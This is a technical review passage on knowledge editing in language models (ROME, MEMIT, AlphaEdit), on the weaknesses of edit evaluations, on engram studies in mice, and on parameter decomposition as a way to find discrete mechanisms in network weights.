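Ordinary training on one fact damaged most neighbouring facts in GPT-J, while ROME lowered the score on them by only about four points. The edits also affected longer texts. After the edit about Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer.

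These tests are easy in one respect, because the new answer only has to score higher than one alternative. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) identified teacher forcing as another weakness of the usual tests. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model gets the first word wrong, the tester supplies "Horacio" anyway and gives the model credit if it then produces "Coppola". Many tests also cut the output off at the length of the right answer, which hides anything the model would have generated next.

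When Yang and colleagues let Llama 2 answer freely, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of its mistakes, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. ROME corrected 58.5%, while a method that stores its edits in an added module corrected only 1.2%, largely because models edited this way went on to produce errors after the right answer. According to *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), existing methods still often do well under teacher forcing and much worse when the model has to continue from its own output.

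### Thousands of edits

A single edit to a fresh model is a limited test, since a person changes many beliefs in a lifetime. In Yang and colleagues' free-answer test, average success fell to about 10% after only 1,000 successive edits. Each edit disturbs other facts a little, and the disturbances add up.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed restricting edits to directions that other facts don't use. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute a matrix $P$ that removes from any edit $\Delta$ the part that would act on those keys. If $K_0$ contains the keys, then $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, so

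$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0,$$

and the layer's response to those facts can't change, however large the edit. In the example with two-entry keys, protecting the fact at (0.6, 0.8) leaves only the direction (0.8, −0.6) for edits, which is enough to change the fact at (1, 0).

They compared the method with ROME and with MEMIT, ROME's successor, which can insert many facts at once and spreads them over several layers. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the CounterFact scores, again in percent, were:

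| Method | New answer preferred | Also in paraphrases | Neighbours still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Each score compares two answers, so a model choosing between them at random would get about 50%. By that standard, ROME and MEMIT erased the model's knowledge of the neighbours. AlphaEdit did much better but still lowered the score by more than 20 points, despite a proof that protected facts stay the same.

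AlphaEdit's proof assumes that there are directions in which the protected keys have no component. A key in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 entries, and 100,000 varied keys can easily have some component in every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if the keys' components along it are very small. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured AlphaEdit's disturbance of old knowledge and found that it isn't zero, grows with the number of edits, and often exceeds MEMIT's. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists later methods, including one that updates the protected directions as edits accumulate.

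Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits and then tested larger numbers. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only 48 to 49% of the time. At 10,000, two models were still at that level, Llama 3 8B had recovered to 69%, and GPT-J was back at 98%. It's hard to see why more edits would repair a damaged model, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. The damage to Llama 3 8B's general knowledge is clearer. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

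The researchers also found that the method worked on Qwen2.5 but largely failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because those models arrange their layers differently. Even at 2,000 edits, the edited models' longer texts were often incoherent, and the researchers couldn't establish whether the editing or a software fault was the cause.

Protecting other facts also makes some edits harder. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that if the key of the fact to be changed lies mostly in directions that other facts use, the projection removes most of the edit. Two facts can therefore be changed more or less independently, depending on how much their keys overlap.

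### Where a fact is and where an edit works

A successful edit at a certain layer looks like evidence that the layer stored the fact. Meng and colleagues reasoned partly in this way. They had chosen which layers to edit by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations one place at a time. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring layer 15 at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. Edits also worked best in the middle layers.

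In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. If an edit works by changing the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, the correlation between the tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

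ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there may have been little variation for tracing to explain. They also used other editing methods and other tasks, including making a fact less likely without putting another in its place. Success varied more in these tests, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

Part of the explanation is that tracing examines activations, while editing changes weights. Tracing finds where information about the Space Needle passes through the model in a particular run. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up over five or ten others. If so, many layers could store a given fact, though only some do.

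### A changed item or a new one

Within a single matrix, overriding a fact is the same as replacing it. Suppose a matrix memory stores the value $v$ under a key $k$ of length 1 that is orthogonal to the other keys. Adding $(v_*-v)k^{\mathsf T}$ gives exactly the matrix that storing $v_*$ originally would have produced, so no trace of the old item remains.

But a language model has many such matrices. If several of them contribute to "Seattle" and an editor changes one, the new value has to outweigh the contributions of the rest. The old fact might then still influence outputs that the edit doesn't change.

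There is some evidence that edited models still rely on the old facts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, asked edited models to complete statements and also to judge whether statements were true. On one dataset, Qwen2.5 7B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer for 93% of the facts but judged the matching statement correctly only 37% of the time. Each statement was true according to the edit, so the model was rejecting most of them. It may still have been relying on the old facts, or it may have had a general tendency to answer "false". The paper also cites work in which carefully chosen prompts made edited models return to their original answers, and other work in which edited models failed at questions that take several steps. Such a question might require a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris to infer that it is in France.

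In their most striking test, Liu, Xu and colleagues used negation. After an edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, many models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". With Llama 3 8B, nine editing methods produced the new answer after "not" in 52 to 89% of cases on three datasets, but in only 4 to 8% on a fourth. They conclude that edits tend to link a name to a word regardless of what the sentence means. This is plausible, but language models can also handle negation badly for unedited facts. To attribute the errors to the edit, one would need to know how often the original model completes the same sentence with "French".

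Even a successful edit may change less than a whole belief. Meng and colleagues found that their editing method, ROME, needs separate edits for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle." Most people would say that someone who accepts both sentences has one belief, but the item ROME edits is more like a one-way association from one name to another.

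Some evidence also supports the opposite view, that editing reveals facts the model already stored separately. A single edit carries over to almost all paraphrases and spares most neighbours, which would be surprising if the model's stored facts were heavily entangled. ROME also uses keys that the model itself produces, so the model must already distinguish the Space Needle from other subjects. This shows the model has a separate way of looking up the Space Needle, but the value ROME puts there comes from the editor's search.

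The added matrix counts as functionally discrete, because an editor who keeps a copy can subtract it and restore the original model exactly. It may be possible to find the matrix without a copy, since *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME edit can reveal which layer someone has edited. So an item can share its weights with thousands of facts and still be gained or lost by itself, which Ramsey and colleagues' examples made hard to imagine. But an editor built this item, and nobody has such a matrix for a fact that the model learned in training.

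Hetherington and Seidenberg's relearning measure could help decide between the two views. If an edit replaces a fact, the model should take about as long to relearn the old answer as to learn an equally unfamiliar one. If the old fact survives in other layers, the model should relearn it much faster.

### Two memories in the same neurons

Neuroscientists ask a similar question about engrams, or memory traces in the brain. *Representational formats of human memory traces* describes an influential view, dating back to Richard Semon, that each engram corresponds to exactly one memory and can in principle be found and manipulated. To test such ideas in mice, researchers make the neurons that are active during learning produce a protein that lets the researchers silence or activate those neurons later.

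*The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* reports that two memories an animal forms within a few hours of each other tend to use overlapping groups of neurons. When researchers silenced the neurons that two memories shared, recalling one memory no longer triggered the other, but both remained intact. The shared neurons seem to link the memories, and neither memory depends on them alone.

The brain also has some control over how many neurons two memories share. In *The prefrontal cortex controls memory organization in the hippocampus*, mice explored two places seven days apart. Switching off part of the prefrontal cortex during the second visit increased the overlap between the groups of neurons for the two places in one region of the hippocampus, which a shortage of neurons wouldn't explain. The overlap didn't increase in two other regions.

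Silencing neurons is a crude way to separate two memories because, as *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* explains, the label covers the whole cell. A neuron has many synapses, the connections through which it receives signals from other neurons, and these are the closest thing in a brain to an artificial network's weights. Abdou and colleagues (2018) weakened specific synapses in mice and erased one of two memories stored in overlapping groups of neurons, while the other memory survived.

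The mouse experiment is better evidence of a discrete item than any edit to a language model, because the mouse had formed the memory itself and the experimenters put nothing in its place. But it mainly shows that memories can share neurons without sharing the synapses that matter most for recall. Similarly, the three features in the toy network shared two neurons, but each weight served only one feature. Ramsey and colleagues' argument is about items that share the weights themselves. An intact second memory doesn't show that the weakened synapses stored nothing else.

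## Whether the weights divide into separate mechanisms

If an editor adds a fact to a model by adding a matrix to its weights, the editor can later subtract that matrix. To remove a fact that the model learned in training, someone would first have to find the matrix for that fact. Knowing the model's features isn't enough, because features describe what a layer represents on a given input but not which weights computed that representation. For example, suppose a unit takes input from two other units whose values are always equal. On any input, weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all give the unit the same activation, so no one can tell from the activations which weights the network has.

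Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing up the weights instead. Their approach, parameter decomposition, treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of vectors of the same length, called components. A component can involve weights in any number of layers. They argue that if a network uses a single mechanism to store the knowledge that the sky is blue, one such vector implements that mechanism, however many neurons it involves. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network uses the knowledge.

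### Three demands on the components

There are endless ways to write a vector as a sum, so Braun and colleagues add three demands. The components must add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input (minimality), and each should involve as little machinery as possible (simplicity). Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, repeats three steps:

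1. Run the network on an input $x$ and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
2. Add up only the $k$ components with the highest estimates, and run the network again with this sum as its weights.
3. Adjust the components to reduce three losses.

If $\theta$ is the original vector, $P_c$ are the components and $S(x)$ is the chosen set of $k$, the losses are, up to constants,

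$$\underbrace{\Big\|\theta-\sum_c P_c\Big\|^2}_{\text{faithfulness}},\qquad \underbrace{D\Big(f_\theta(x),\;f_{\sum_{c\in S(x)}P_c}(x)\Big)}_{\text{minimality}},\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{c\in S(x)}\sum_m|\lambda_{c,m}|^p}_{\text{simplicity}}.$$

$D$ measures how much the output changes when only the chosen components are kept. The numbers $\lambda_{c,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$, which give the strengths of its rank-one parts. When $p$ is between 0 and 1, one strong part adds less to the loss than several weak ones.

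In the matrix memory, the components that minimality selects depend on the inputs as well as on the weights. The matrix is the sum of items 1 and 2 and also the sum of items A and B, and all four items have rank one. If the memory only receives the keys $x_1$ and $x_2$, each input needs just one of items 1 and 2 but both A and B, so items 1 and 2 are the minimal choice. If it only receives the keys of A and B, then A and B are the minimal choice. If all four keys are equally common, the two pairs tie.

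### Networks with a known answer

Braun and colleagues tried the method on three toy networks. In the toy model of superposed features, they took the true mechanisms to be the columns of the weight matrix, one for each feature. With 40 features in ten neurons, the method found a component for each column that pointed in almost the same direction (an average cosine similarity of 0.996), though the components were about 6% too short. A singular value decomposition could not have found all 40, because it gives at most ten parts.

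The second network had 100 inputs and computed $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each, using only 50 hidden neurons. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used the same neurons that the network used for that function. Removing half of the components hardly changed the output as long as the ones for the active inputs remained. But some components also partly computed a second function. This happened more often in the third network, which spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

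The method was impractical for larger networks because it worked only if the researchers chose $k$ and other settings well, and because each component took up as much memory as the whole network.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes a successor that needs less compute and splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. Small helper networks predict each piece's causal importance $g$ for the current input, from 0 to 1, so there is no $k$ to choose. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between $g$ and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A piece with $g = 1$ stays intact, while one with $g = 0$ may shrink by any amount. The loss has four terms, which penalize four things: any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights, changes in the output when pieces shrink in all layers at once, changes in the output when they shrink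 in one layer at a time, and high values of $g$.

On the toy model of superposed features, the pieces matched the columns' directions to three decimal places and their lengths to within about 1%. The method also worked on a three-layer network where its predecessor had failed, although results on the multi-layer networks varied with the random starting weights.

The two methods disagreed about the second toy network. The older method split the network's output weights into 100 components, one per function, while the newer one found a single rank-50 block that the network uses on every input. The supposedly known answer for that matrix was partly a guess. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, it was at first unclear which result was right, and the older one probably came from a badly chosen $k$.

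Braun and colleagues chose the columns as the true mechanisms by arguing that they are faithful, minimal and simple. Recovering the columns therefore shows that training can find parts that meet these three criteria, but it isn't independent evidence that parts meeting them are real.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They made two main changes to the stochastic method.

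The first change is to add an adversary that searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal does the most damage. The paper illustrates the need for this with a useless decomposition that has one component for every training example. Each component reproduces the network's output on its own example and counts as unimportant on all others. This decomposition is just a lookup table, but it passes any test that keeps only the important component. It fails when some of the other components are also kept, because they disturb the output.

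The second change is a penalty on pieces that the network needs often. Suppose a layer turns a pattern for dogs into "fur" and a pattern for cats into "fur". The two rank-one matrices add up to

$$y_{\text{fur}}\,x_{\text{dog}}^{\mathsf T} + y_{\text{fur}}\,x_{\text{cat}}^{\mathsf T} = y_{\text{fur}}\,(x_{\text{dog}}+x_{\text{cat}})^{\mathsf T},$$

which also has rank one. Each input needs one piece whether we split the matrix or not, so the earlier losses can't decide between two facts and one fact about both animals. The new penalty favours two, because each is then needed half as often.

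About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were used, with an average of 205 at each token. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to "it" or to conjunctions like "and" and "or". One pair, which made the model attend to recent words, was spread over several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have missed part of it.

The decomposition only approximately reproduced the model's predictions. The last column of this table gives the share of its original training that the model needed to predict as well as the decomposition.

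| Weights in place | Prediction loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The adversary exposed a more serious problem. After 20 steps of searching, the model's predictions diverged moderately from the original's, by 0.83. After 320 steps the divergence was 40, so some combinations of "unimportant" pieces mattered a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete resistance to such attacks, because an adversary can add up many tiny disturbances that would never matter together in practice. They haven't settled how much resistance to require.

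They also edited by hand a piece of the weights that the model needed almost only at the start of emoticons, changing that piece's output so that the model would predict the "o" of a surprised face. The edit worked, but an ordinary adjustment to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, had fewer side effects, even though they had chosen a case that favoured the hand edit.

### Many functions from few neurons

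The toy model of superposed features stores values and reads them back, but a network also has to compute new features from old ones. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network can do this with shared neurons. The paper's main example is computing, for every pair of on-off features, whether both are present. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$.

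In this design, each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it responds only if at least two inputs in its subset are present. The average activation of the neurons connected to both "dog" and "fur" indicates whether both are present.

For example, a network might have 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, with each neuron connected to a tenth of the inputs. About 100 neurons are connected to both "dog" and "fur". If both features are present, all 100 respond and their average activation is at least 1. If "dog" occurs with "scales" instead, only the ten or so of these neurons that are also connected to "scales" respond, and the average is about 0.1. The network can detect all 499,500 pairs this way, as long as few features are present at once. Each weight from "dog" helps detect about 100 pairs.

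This design starts from inputs that each have their own unit. If the inputs are in superposition, a single layer needs about $\sqrt m$ neurons for $m$ inputs. Errors build up over layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct them. A deep network of width $d$ can then emulate a sparse logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) used a counting argument to prove a lower bound on the number of bits a network's weights must hold. If one architecture must be able to perform any reordering of 1,000 inputs, depending on its weights, then each of the 1,000! reorderings needs different weights. The weights must therefore hold at least $\log_2(1000!)$, or about 8,530 bits. The same reasoning applies to a chosen list of pairs, and a similar bound holds even if the network is allowed some errors.

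| Result | Task | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | A deep sparse circuit of width $m$ | about $m^{2/3}$ are enough |
| Adler and Shavit | Any $m'$ chosen pairs | about $\sqrt{m'}\,\log m'$ are enough |
| Adler and Shavit | Any $m'$ chosen pairs | at least about $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ |

The first row ignores logarithmic factors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links Adler and Shavit's higher capacity to their use of a threshold after every stage. The lower bound means $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. Ignoring constants, 10,000 neurons can compute at most about 7.5 million features, far fewer than the 72 billion nearly perpendicular directions they can hold.

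These bounds suggest that mechanisms are much less crowded in the weights than features are in the neurons. A layer of 10,000 neurons has 100 million weights for its 7.5 million features. Braun and colleagues likewise expect no more mechanisms than weights, so mechanisms can be linearly independent vectors even when features can't. Mechanisms can be independent even if they use the same weights. For example, items 1 and 2 in the matrix memory both use all eight weights, but as vectors of eight numbers they are at right angles.

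A network can compute a function without having a separate component for it. The input weights of the random design divide naturally into 1,000 components, one for each input feature, and the network needs each component only when its feature is present. It computes "dog and fur" when the "dog" and "fur" components act on the same neurons and the ReLU removes sums that are too small, so no single component is the mechanism for that function. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the pairs readable, so being able to read a function from a layer doesn't show that training built a mechanism for it.

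### Real parts or convenient ones

The best evidence that parameter decomposition finds real parts is that it leaves extra capacity unused. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation, used nearly all the entries they had. A transcoder can always add a narrower feature, but parameter decomposition has less freedom to add pieces because they must add up to fixed weights.

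Yet runs with different random seeds produce different pieces. The average cosine similarity between a rank-one piece and its closest match in another run was only 0.28, up from 0.01 before training. Compared separately, the reading and writing directions scored about 0.5, while the best transcoders scored 0.81.

Different runs can find the same number of pieces without finding the same pieces. A block of rank 50 always needs 50 rank-one pieces, but one can choose them in infinitely many ways. If this freedom fully explained the disagreement, grouping the pieces into larger components should have made the runs agree. Grouping raised the similarity only to 0.32, although Bushnaq and colleagues had not tuned it carefully. They suspect there may be a space of equally good decompositions, and they value faithfulness to the model's computation more than agreement between runs.

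The simplicity demand also involves choices that the network doesn't determine. Rank is defined for single matrices, so the methods tend to favour mechanisms that lie in one layer over equivalent ones spread across several. The split between fur on dogs and fur on cats depends on a particular penalty, which Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim is the best one. However, that penalty doesn't allow facts to be split without limit. If the layer receives the same pattern for dogs in every context, processing dogs always requires the whole dog piece, so splitting it would only mean that the network needs two pieces instead of one.

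So the demands do exclude many arbitrary divisions, including lookup tables. The evidence doesn't show that they leave only one.

### A component as the vehicle of a belief

Because components consist of weights, they are better candidates for lasting beliefs than features are. They also offer an answer to Ramsey and colleagues, who denied that a network's dispositions are discrete when the same weights underlie them all. One could subtract a component even if it used the same weights as every other component.

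The random design shows how this might work for a few propositions. Suppose an output unit means "true", and for each true proposition we add to the output weights a component that averages the neurons for its pair. "Dogs have fur" then has its own component, although it shares the input weights from "dog" with every other proposition about dogs. Subtracting that component makes the network reject "Dogs have fur" and still accept the rest, if there are few enough propositions for interference to stay below the threshold.

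The components that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, such as one that detects a conjunction or one that attends to the previous word, are more like steps in an algorithm than beliefs. Braun and colleagues had suggested thinking of components this way. A larger model might have a component for a single fact, or it might produce the fact through many general components, none of them specific to it. The second possibility resembles Network A, where one rule could have replaced 16 stored propositions.

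Causal importance doesn't show which belief Clouseau used, either. Suppose his memory receives both keys at once, so that either belief is enough to reach his conclusion, and only the conclusion counts as the output. A decomposition can mark the train component as important and the hotel component as unimportant, because every combination that keeps the train component gives the right conclusion. It could also do the reverse. The penalty on importance discourages marking both components as important, even though both beliefs contributed.

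Edited models would allow a better test than the toy networks. Researchers could insert a few hundred facts with ROME, decompose the edited model, and check whether the inserted matrices reappear as components. They would then judge the result against a record of the edits rather than by the demands being tested.
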